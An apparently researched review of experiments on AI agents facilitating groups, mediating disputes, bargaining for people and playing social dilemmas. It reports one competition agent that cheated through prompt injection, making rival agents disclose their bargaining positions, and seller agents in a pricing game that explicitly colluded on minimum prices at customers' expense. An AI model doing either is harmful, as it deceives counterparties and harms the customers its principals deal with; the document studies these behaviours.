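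GPT-5 followed the chat without knowing the candidates' ratings or which candidate was best. After new messages, it scored how useful three interventions would be: summarising the discussion, encouraging a quiet member to speak, or arguing against an emerging consensus. It intervened only if the top option scored above 70 out of 100. Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups agreed on the best candidate (32.6%). With one, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. Groups whose facilitator wrote to everyone also revealed more private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7.

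This is the best evidence so far that a model can improve what a group agrees on. But a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and facilitation also made groups much more likely to vote unanimously overall. So part of the gain may have come from persuading a lone dissenter to join two people who were already right. Córdova and colleagues note that an earlier experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), got groups to share more information but did not reliably improve their decisions. They suggest that their choice of interventions explains the different result, but they did not test the three interventions separately.

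A model can also help before the discussion starts. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, had some participants think through their views with a chatbot before they met in groups. Across 391 groups, this improved the quality of discussion by about 0.3 standard deviations on an index that covers behaviors such as giving reasons and respecting counterarguments. Groups do not score higher on the index merely for ending up united. The improvement was greatest where groups disagreed.

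### Knowing when to stay silent

A facilitator that speaks too often disrupts the discussion. In *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems* (2025), models facilitating simulated discussions spoke at nearly every opportunity, despite instructions to act only when necessary. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos, 2026) compared six open models with ten human experts on excerpts from real discussions. The experts usually preferred not to intervene, while the models often chose to add encouragement, even when people were exchanging stories without any conflict.

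However, when the task was to predict where real facilitators had spoken, only some of the same models intervened almost constantly, and others hardly ever did. A much smaller model trained for this task was more consistent. All six models are well behind today's best, and the threshold that Córdova and colleagues set for GPT-5 may be a simple way to keep a newer model from intervening too often.

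### Mediating a dispute

Disputes allow a more direct test of mutual gains, because researchers can ask what each side wants and score the settlement for both. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) staged a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer wants a refund, the seller refuses, and each has posted a bad review of the other. The buyer gave 57 of 100 points to the refund and only 14 to keeping the review of the seller online. A seller who cares most about that review can offer the refund in return for its removal, and both get what they value most.

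GPT-5 mediated some disputes, untrained people mediated others, and the rest had no mediator. All mediators could see what both sides wanted. GPT-5 suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Negative emotion in the seller's messages fell after GPT-5 spoke, but not significantly after a human mediator spoke. However, the emotions were rated by another model, whose ratings of anger agreed only moderately with people's ratings.

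It is less clear that the AI produced better settlements. Talks broke down in 47% of disputes with the AI, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human, but these differences could easily be chance. When the two sides' priorities left more room for a trade, their combined score seemed to be higher with the AI than with human mediators, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). A breakdown counted as zero for both sides, so a higher combined score could reflect more deals, better deals or both.

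The same pattern was significant for the seller's score but not for the buyer's. Hale and Gratch did not test whether the two effects differed, so this is not good evidence that the AI favoured sellers. The buyer was always a language model, GPT-4o, so a mediator that calms this kind of dispute may be less effective with two angry people.

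## How do AI agents bargain for the people they represent?

A bargaining agent works for one side, unlike a mediator, which works for both. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use such agents to agree terms with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan (2026). An agent can help the side it represents by finding a deal worth more to both sides, or by getting a larger share of the deal's value. Only the first is cooperation, and many bargaining results don't separate the two.

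### What makes a bargain good

Suppose Ana would rather keep her bicycle than sell it for less than $40, and Ben can get a similar one elsewhere for $70. These limits are their reservation prices, and they depend on what each would do without a deal. Any price between $40 and $70 leaves both better off, so they have a $30 surplus to divide. At $50, Ana gains $10 and Ben gains $20. If Ana's limit were $80, there would be no surplus, and they should not make a deal.

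*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) judges bargaining agents on whether they refuse every deal worse than their reservation price, reach agreement when a surplus exists, and get a good share of that surplus.

When price is the only issue, it doesn't change the size of the surplus. Raising the price from $50 to $60 moves $10 from Ben to Ana, so they can only gain together by reaching a deal. With several issues, two sides can also enlarge the surplus. Suppose a landlord and a tenant are negotiating a move-in date and the length of a lease. The tenant gives 80 points to an early date and 20 to a short lease. The landlord gives 80 points to a long lease and 20 to a late date. A halfway compromise on an issue is worth half its points to each side, and each side has another option worth 30 points.

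| Agreement | Tenant | Landlord | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Halfway on both issues | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Early date, long lease | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Early date, halfway on the lease | 90 | 40 | 130 |

Splitting each issue evenly gives each side 20 points more than no deal, but each gains 50 points if the landlord gives way on the date and the tenant gives way on the lease. Negotiators call this log-rolling. To do this, someone has to discover that the two sides care most about different things.

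The last row shows what a hard bargainer might do. The tenant's agent holds out for a shorter lease, which gains the tenant 10 points but loses the landlord 40. The landlord may still accept, because it gets 40 points from this deal and only 30 if it refuses. The agent has served its principal well, but the deal is worth 30 points less to the two sides combined.

### A market with real goods

The agents in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

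The agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total. These figures don't give a deal rate as Bergemann and colleagues define it, because many unsold items may have had no willing buyer. Employees rated the deals as about equally fair to both sides, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But the short interviews had limits. For example, one employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

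Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people, and only one run counted. In two runs, including the one that counted, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more than those represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

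These price differences show agents claiming a larger share of a deal's value, since every extra dollar for a seller comes from the buyer. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Stronger agents might create more value, or an Opus agent in a mixed market may just reach a good offer before a Haiku agent does. The run that counted had 186 deals, while the other three averaged 199, even though two of those included Haiku agents. So there is no sign that stronger agents increased the total number of trades.

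Employees with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. In an ordinary market, people would see the deal they got but not the one they might have got, which is the explanation Baronchelli (2026) suggests in *Who governs the swarm?* But in this experiment, the employees saw their results from all four runs before they learned how the runs differed. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. A few dollars are easy to overlook when two sets of purchases contain different things, but people might well notice a larger loss.

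### Does a stronger model get better terms?

Tournaments between models allow many more comparisons, though no real person gains or loses anything in them. Bergemann and colleagues had five models from 2025 bargain over the prices of 600 items from Craigslist and Amazon listings. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for 15,000 negotiations in total. When a deal could benefit both sides, the models reached one 86% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and its role.

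OpenAI's o3 got the largest share of the surplus in both roles, 47.2% as a buyer and 77.0% as a seller. It also had the highest deal rates, 98.0% and 95.6%. As a seller, it opened at about three times its reservation price and then conceded faster than any other model. Among buyers, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest, but it got only 24.3% of the surplus and failed to reach a deal more often than any other buyer. An accommodating agent can therefore still be bad at reaching agreement, though one model's results can't prove that conceding quickly causes talks to fail.

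In a third of the scenarios, no price suited both sides. When GPT-4.1 was the seller and o3 the buyer, GPT-4.1 still accepted a loss in 11.5% of these scenarios. A test that counted every agreement as a success would reward both models for such deals.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) more clearly separates creating value from claiming it. The agents negotiated a supply contract with two terms, the quantity a buyer orders and the total it pays. The quantity determines the size of the surplus, and the payment divides it. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

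When models bargained with copies of themselves, they agreed 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the largest possible surplus, ignoring the cost of delay. Stronger models were better at creating value and avoiding bad deals. The companies' strongest models achieved 98.9% of the possible surplus, compared with 91.0% for their weakest. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, which the strongest never did.

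Stronger models were not always better at claiming value. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one did slightly better. Against the same GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the surplus and a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2%. But Alibaba's strongest model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the strongest models from OpenAI and Google, even though it was about as good as them at creating value. Project Deal compared two models from one company, so its result may not hold between companies.

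A principal may also have more influence through the prompt than through the choice of model. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side would lose from delay. The experiment's design explained some of the variation in how the agents divided the surplus, and these figures accounted for 90% of that explained variation.

### Do agents find the trades?

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) tested whether agents can find trades like the one between the landlord and the tenant. Two copies of Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, bargained over a car purchase with ten terms, including the price, colour, delivery date and warranty. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked list of what the other side valued. An agent with this list should give way on terms that matter little to its own side and ask for something important in return.

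The agents usually identified the other side's priorities correctly in their written reasoning, but they used this knowledge poorly. When neither side had a list, 13% of negotiations ended with no deal, compared with 22% when only the seller had one. The buyer's average score also rose from 0.65 to 0.72 and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40, on a scale from 0 (the worst acceptable deal) to 1 (the ideal deal). Sellers tended to offer what they knew the buyer wanted without getting much in return.

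When both sides had lists, their combined score rose by about 5%, but the sellers' average was still lower than with no lists, so the gain was not mutual. Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to name a concession and a demand before each offer. This did not bring deals closer to the best available trades, and among agents with lists it raised the failure rate from 13% to 20%. The agents could describe a trade but had trouble working one out over several rounds.

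Good instructions can help more than that. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The agents bargained about 120,000 times over a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair. The version published in 2026 covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan.

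Agents whose instructions emphasised warmth reached more deals, and so created more value in the lease and job negotiations, but they got less for themselves per deal. Agents with more dominant instructions got more per deal but created less value. Vaccaro and colleagues did not assign these styles at random, so warm and dominant instructions may have differed in other ways.

The entry with the best combined performance told its agent to work out its goals, its walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities before bargaining. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and the 93rd for claiming it, so an agent can do well at both. Another entry claimed the most value by cheating. Its messages contained commands that made other agents reveal their bargaining positions, which is called prompt injection. The agents it dealt with rated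 the experience among the worst in the competition.

In Project Deal, by contrast, people who asked for hard bargaining got no significant benefit from it. Their items sold for about $6 more, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices. A remark in a short interview may influence an agent less than a prompt that someone has spent days refining.

Like people, even the best of these agents miss some of the available surplus. *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with several leading models in the same multiplayer bargaining games. Groups of people and groups of models achieved similar total surpluses, although the models bargained more conservatively.

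### Choosing whom to deal with

In a market, an agent also has to find the right partner. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. A purchase had value only if it met every requirement, and the customer's score was that value minus the price. The main measure was consumer welfare, the sum of all the customers' scores, rather than the deal rate. Because the customers were fictional, the experiment could not test whether people notice a bad deal.

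When agents started with the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. They did worse when they had to search for businesses themselves. Longer lists of search results also lowered welfare. In the larger restaurant market, going from 3 results to 100 reduced it by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4o, but Bansal and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning, so comparing the two is not a fair test of whether stronger models do better.

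Most agents contacted only a few businesses. They accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never chose the third offer. A business that sells to such agents gains more by replying fast than by improving its offer.

Consumer welfare is a reasonable measure of a shopping agent, but it counts only the buyer's side of the sale. If an agent talks a restaurant down by $2, consumer welfare rises by $2, and the measure leaves out the restaurant's loss.

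de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, scored both sides of a simulated freight market. Shippers and carriers first agreed prices, and a matching procedure then decided which of the agreed deals went ahead. Nine open language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest specialised programs and won none. These were fairly small models, and the leading commercial ones might do better.

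The specialised programs had weaknesses too. One carrier program trained only on one-to-one negotiations found a match 62% of the time, but this fell to 16% when shippers were scarce and it had to compete for them. Testing it with one partner at a time would not have revealed this weakness.

### When sellers cooperate against buyers

In all these markets, buyers and sellers both had agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which only the sellers had agents. Three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price for their goods, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Economists call this kind of game Bertrand competition. Customers buy from the cheapest seller, so each seller has a reason to undercut the others until the price is close to wholesale. For the sellers, this is a social dilemma in which undercutting counts as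 defection.

When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one pointed out that they all had the same wholesale price of 10, and that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When they could not communicate directly, they matched one another's prices to the penny through the public listings.

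Matching prices is weaker evidence of collusion than an agreed minimum, because competing petrol stations also match each other's prices. But matching harms customers if it keeps prices above the competitive level. Baronchelli describes two earlier studies in which this happened. Calvano and colleagues found that simple learning algorithms learned to charge above-competitive prices without communicating. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found the same with language models, and small changes to harmless-looking instructions affected how far prices rose. Removing the private channel is therefore not enough to prevent the harm.

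A made-up example shows how much the verdict on an agreement depends on whose interests are counted. Suppose the wholesale price is 10 and there are 100 customers, of whom 60 would pay up to 20 and 40 up to 14. Competition brings the retail price to 11, and the sellers then agree to charge at least 16.

| | Price of 11 | Price of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who buy | 100 | 60 |
| Sellers' total profit | 100 | 360 |
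| Customers' total gain | 660 | 240 |
| Total for everyone | 760 | 600 |

A score based only on the players' joint payoff would rise from 100 to 360, so the agreement would count as a great success. The sellers recognised a common interest, communicated and settled on a rule, all of which a test of cooperation would reward. But the customers lose 420, while the sellers gain only 260. The difference comes from the 40 customers who no longer buy the good, although they would have paid more than it cost to supply.

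Adding the customers' payoffs to the score would catch this case but not every case. If all 100 customers were willing to pay up to 20, they would all still buy at 16. The total would be 1,000 at either price, so the score would not change, even though 500 had moved from customers to sellers. The agreement would still fail a test for mutual gains that included the customers, because it leaves them worse off.

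However, a rule that no outsider may lose anything would be too strict. A seller who cuts prices takes business from rivals, and whoever buys Ana's bicycle disappoints the next person who wanted it. A tester has to decide which outsiders count and what to compare their outcome with. In the pricing game, the obvious comparison is the price customers would pay if the sellers competed. By that standard, an agent that refused to join the agreement and undercut the agreed price would deserve credit, even though a score based on the sellers' joint payoff would count this as a defection.

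## Do models cooperate when selfishness pays?

The sellers in the pricing game cooperated at their customers' expense. Most laboratory social dilemmas have no outsiders, so mutual cooperation is better for everyone involved. Researchers have tested language models in many such games, mostly without contracts, mediators or other arrangements that give a selfish player a reason to cooperate. The results range from almost total cooperation to almost total defection, partly because the prompts give the models different goals.

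### Repeated games with older models

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two earlier OpenAI models, all several generations behind today's. The models played 144 kinds of two-player game for ten rounds each. A model's score was its points divided by the most it could have got if both players had acted in its favour. GPT-4 scored 0.99 in games where one outcome is best for both players, 0.87 in the prisoner's dilemma family, and 0.80 in the family that includes the two concert-goers' problem (the Battle of the Sexes).

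A model's score in the prisoner's dilemma counts only its own points, so a high score doesn't show that it cooperated. In the version that Akata and colleagues studied most closely, mutual cooperation gave each player 8 points, mutual defection gave each 5, and a lone defector got 10 while the other player got 0. GPT-4 started by cooperating but never cooperated again once its partner had defected. Against a partner that defects once and then cooperates for nine rounds, GPT-4 therefore gets 90 points and the partner gets 10. If GPT-4 had cooperated in those nine rounds, it would have got 72 and the partner 82, so defecting raised GPT-4's score by 18 points and reduced its partner's by 72.

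GPT-4 was also told how many rounds there would be, and standard game theory recommends defecting throughout when players know this. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both players should defect in it. Cooperating in the second-to-last round therefore can't win cooperation in the last, so they should defect there too, and so on back to the first round. GPT-4 became more forgiving when told in the prompt that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

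In the Battle of the Sexes, each player got 10 points for meeting at their own favourite event, 7 for meeting at the other's, and 0 if they went to different events. People often solve this by taking turns. When GPT-4 played with a program that took turns, it kept choosing its own favourite, so the two met only every other round. Over ten rounds, that gives 50 points to GPT-4 and 35 to its partner, while taking turns would have given them 85 each. GPT-4's choices lowered both players' scores, unlike its continued defection after its partner defected in the prisoner's dilemma.

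When asked to predict its partner's moves, GPT-4 got them right from the fifth round onwards, but it didn't use these predictions to choose its own moves. It started taking turns once the prompt told it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. Akata and colleagues then had 195 people play against GPT-4 with and without this prompt. With the prompt, people matched GPT-4's choices more often in the Battle of the Sexes and scored more points. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores did not.

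Some later models coordinate better. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), pairs of Claude 3.5 agents almost always chose the same event by the end of a repeated Battle of the Sexes, while GPT-4o was moderately successful and Llama 3.1 405B mostly failed. However, agents can also match if one always gives way, which is less fair than taking turns.

### Does reasoning make models more selfish?

Reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested whether this makes them less cooperative. They first had GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, play a four-player public goods game. Each player has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a project. The game doubles the contributions and splits them equally among all four players. A contributor therefore loses 50 points, but the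 group gains 100.

GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again reduced contributions by 58%.

Li and Shirado then compared each of four reasoning models with a similar model without explicit reasoning. Besides the public goods game, the models played a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player could keep 100 points or give them to a partner, who would receive 200. They also played a dictator game, in which they chose how many of their 100 points to give to a partner who had none. Each model played each game 100 times.

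| Model | Reasoning | Average gift, dictator game | Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation, public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 | Yes | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Yes | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 41% | 100% | 99% |
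| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | Yes | 32% | 96% | 93% |

The reasoning model gave less in every comparison, but the size of the difference varied greatly. Claude cooperated almost every time even with extended thinking, while DeepSeek-V3 nearly always defected in the prisoner's dilemma without extended thinking. The dictator game tests generosity rather than cooperation, because a gift creates no mutual gain.

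Three more games tested whether models would give up points to punish selfish behaviour, which can help a group maintain cooperation. In the first, a player took points from someone else, and the model could give up 6 of its own points to remove 30 from the taker. GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59. In the second, the model was the victim, and GPT-4o punished in 13 trials and o1 in 4. In the third, the model set the smallest share of 100 points it would accept from a partner, and both got nothing if the offer was lower. GPT-4o's minimum averaged 10 points and o1's averaged 7, a difference that could be due to chance. The drop in punishment between non-reasoning and reasoning models was less consistent than the drop in giving. The reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished less than the non-reasoning versions when they were the victim, but more in the other two games.

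In the last experiment, groups of four with different mixes of GPT-4o and o1 played ten rounds of the public goods game. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 earned 740. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o became less cooperative and o1 became more cooperative, but the overall cooperation rate fell from 57.5% to below 50%. The o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents in their own group, yet groups with more o1 agents earned less. A user who compared the two models only within a mixed group would choose o1, but if every user did this, they would all earn less than if they had all chosen GPT-4o.

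### Later evidence on reasoning

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, also found that reasoning models tend to contribute less. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, and each could contribute up to 20 tokens a round. They could also join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another, so the results don't show how much the models would contribute without those incentives. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, GPT-4o 13.7, and the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini 9.2 and 5.4. People in the experiment that inspired this design contributed 18.3. These people also punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite.

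But OpenAI's o3-mini gave more when it reasoned more, contributing 9.3 tokens on its low reasoning setting, 11.1 on medium and 12.6 on high. Yet agents on the high setting ended up with 37 tokens per round, fewer than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed. Punishment probably explains the loss, since it cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. DeepSeek-V3, which defected often in Li and Shirado's study, contributed 14.3 tokens in this game, so a model's behavior in one dilemma can be a poor predictor of its behavior in another.

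By 2026, defection was no longer limited to reasoning models. Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models defected almost every time in one-shot dilemmas, with or without reasoning, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time. They speculate that developers now train even non-reasoning models on text written by reasoning models. But they also instructed the models to maximise their own points, and Li and Shirado did not, so comparing the two studies doesn't show how much the models themselves have changed.

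### Sharing a lake

Testing whether a group can restrain itself over time requires repeated choices. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, and then the agents see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses for good. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, each will have caught 120 tons after a year, but if each takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and they catch nothing more. Even a selfish agent therefore has a reason to preserve the stock, though it would prefer that only the others limit their catches.

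Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, all now old, on this problem and two with the same arithmetic, involving a shared pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o did best, but the resource lasted 12 months in only 53% of its runs, and with most models it never did. The cause seems to have been poor foresight more than greed. When models chose a catch on their own, they picked a sustainable one at most 30% of the time, and models that were better at calculating the sustainable limit kept the resource going longer. Communication also helped, as agents that could not talk overused the resource by 22%. Greed did matter when the researchers introduced it deliberately, and the survival rate fell from 53% to 33% when four GPT-4o agents were joined by a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare.

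In the best-known experiment, Piatti and colleagues tested the moral question "What if everybody does that?" by adding a sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. On average, the resource lasted four months longer and agents collected 29 more units. But the stated amount was the sustainable limit, which agents otherwise had to work out themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether the moral question or being given the limit made the difference. *Theory of Scene* (2026) leaves the sentence out of its version of GovSim because the sentence would supply reasoning that agents should do for themselves.

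Newer models still don't manage the lake reliably. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, under harsher rules that removed any agent too poor to cover its needs. When fish were plentiful and agents had no power to pass laws, 72.5% of groups still had at least one member after 12 rounds, but only 52.5% lasted that long without anyone starving. When the lake shrank until it could barely feed five agents, these figures fell to 20% and 5%. Giving agents equal power may help. In a similar game in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), groups with equal power kept a shared fund near its maximum, while groups with unequal power exhausted it sooner and more often.

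### Paying to prevent a disaster

In these games, taking less or giving more nearly always helps the group. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which contributing is sometimes pointless, so it can distinguish cooperation from a habit of giving. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, they contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool and see what everyone else gave. If the pool reaches 120, they keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, a disaster wipes out everyone's savings with a probability that the players know in advance.

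If every player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps an average of 4 units when the risk of disaster is 90% and 36 when it is 10%. The group does better by reaching the target only when the risk is above 50%.

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models: Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. In groups of identical models, every model except Grok contributed about 20 units at every risk level above zero. Grok usually contributed far more, often after the pool was full. All except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when there was no risk, which lost them units and helped nobody. People playing by the same rules in an earlier experiment responded to the level of risk, reaching the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

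The models did respond to their partners. Huynh and colleagues paired each model with five programmed partners. If the partners always gave nothing, the target was out of reach, and if they always gave 4, they reached it without the model's help, so in both cases the model should have given nothing. No model did this from the start, understandably, since they first had to learn how their partners behaved. Once their contributions could no longer change the outcome, the Claude, Gemini and GPT models gave about 1 unit or less. Qwen still gave 8 to 12 and Grok 11 to 16, perhaps partly because the prompt did not show the running total. When partners gave a fixed amount, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok, and the level of risk explained very little.

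Despite this responsiveness, mixed groups did not reliably reach the target. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached it, with each agent giving exactly its share. When a Qwen agent replaced one of them, only 11 of 30 groups succeeded, because Qwen usually gave nothing in the last round. More generous groups could make up the shortfall, but their generosity also encouraged free-riding. GPT-5.6 Luna gave only 10.5 units when grouped with five Grok agents.

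When asked separately, the Claude, Gemini and GPT models could usually identify whether paying the equal share or paying nothing would earn more at a given risk level. But like GPT-4 in the Battle of the Sexes, they did not act on this knowledge, and contributed about the same amount at every risk level. A player who strongly dislikes risk might reasonably contribute at 10% risk, but risk aversion cannot explain contributions at zero risk.

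### What does defection show?

A model told to maximise its own points in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma follows that instruction by defecting, at least on the standard view that a player should consider only what its choice causes. The near-total defection that Tewolde and colleagues found therefore shows that the models understood the payoffs and followed instructions. It provides little evidence of how the models would treat other people's interests if their instructions allowed them to consider those interests.

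Leaving the goal out of the prompt creates a different problem, because the model has to guess what the points are for. Li and Shirado's prompts described "a game" and said the preferable strategy was uncertain. In one trial, GPT-4o listed ensuring its self-interest as a reasoning step, though the prompt had never mentioned self-interest. Reasoning may therefore lead a model to treat the task as a contest for points, without making it more selfish in general. Li and Shirado suggest that reasoning techniques carry over a competitive approach from earlier work on games like poker, but they did not test this.

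The best way to isolate the effect of the instruction is to change it within a single game. Huynh and colleagues did this by taking a neutrally worded prompt and adding that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered. The table gives each model's average contribution out of 40 units.

| Model | No risk, no stated goal | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
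|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

When given the selfish goal, Claude and Gemini almost stopped contributing at zero risk, so their earlier contributions at that level depended on the lack of a stated goal. But they still contributed the equal share at 10% risk, where a player who cared only about average earnings would contribute nothing. Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from low contributions at low risk to the equal share at high risk. Telling a model to be selfish doesn't reliably make it play selfishly when finding the best choice takes calculation.

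A selfish goal can also favor cooperation when a game is repeated. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) told seven open models to aim for long-term rewards in repeated dilemmas, where each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another. In the prisoner's dilemma, betraying a cooperative partner earned 3 points instead of 2. If the partner then never cooperated again, the betrayer could earn only 1 point instead of 2 in each later round, and nearly 100 more rounds were expected. In 10 of the 28 combinations of model and game, the agents cooperated at least 95% of the time, regardless of how much of the past they could see.

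In the other 18, cooperation declined as the agents saw more history. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it saw the last 2 rounds and 21% when it saw the last 80. Replacing the real history with an invented record of cooperation restored much of the cooperation, so the decline came mainly from what the agents remembered rather than the length of the prompt. The decline was often smaller when the agents answered without written reasoning. Defecting served these agents poorly. In a trust game, Gemma 3 12B's cooperation fell from 51% to 10% as its memory grew, and its reward fell from 8.59 to 5.19.

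## Can models use contracts, mediators and reputation to cooperate?

Developers can try to make agents less selfish through training or prompts. But a marketplace operator has little control over how other people instruct the agents that trade there, and can only change the rules. A cooperation mechanism is an arrangement added to a game that can give players a reason to cooperate even if they care only about their own points.

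### Four mechanisms for one dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The simplest mechanism is to repeat the game. Suppose the same two players meet again after each round with probability d, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. If both keep cooperating, each can expect a total of 2 + 2d + 2d² + … = 2/(1 − d) points. A player who defects from the start gets 3 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + d/(1 − d). Cooperating is at least as good if d is 0.5 or more. At d = 0.8, cooperating yields 10 points on average and defecting yields 7.

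A contract can work even if the players meet only once. Suppose both sign an agreement that a defector owes 2 points to a partner who cooperated. The payoffs become:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Row defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Row now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever Column does, so cooperation is strictly dominant. Any payment above 1 point would have this effect. A selfish player also has a reason to sign, because it can expect 2 points with the contract and 1 without it.

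A mediator in this sense is a program that plays for anyone who delegates their move to it, unlike a human mediator, who can only make suggestions. All the players know its rule beforehand. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Row's points are then:

| | Column delegates | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|---|
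| Row delegates | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Row cooperates | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Row defects | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if Column delegates too. This depends on what the mediator does when only one player delegates. If the mediator always cooperated, a player could defect against anyone who delegated and get 3, which would recreate the original dilemma.

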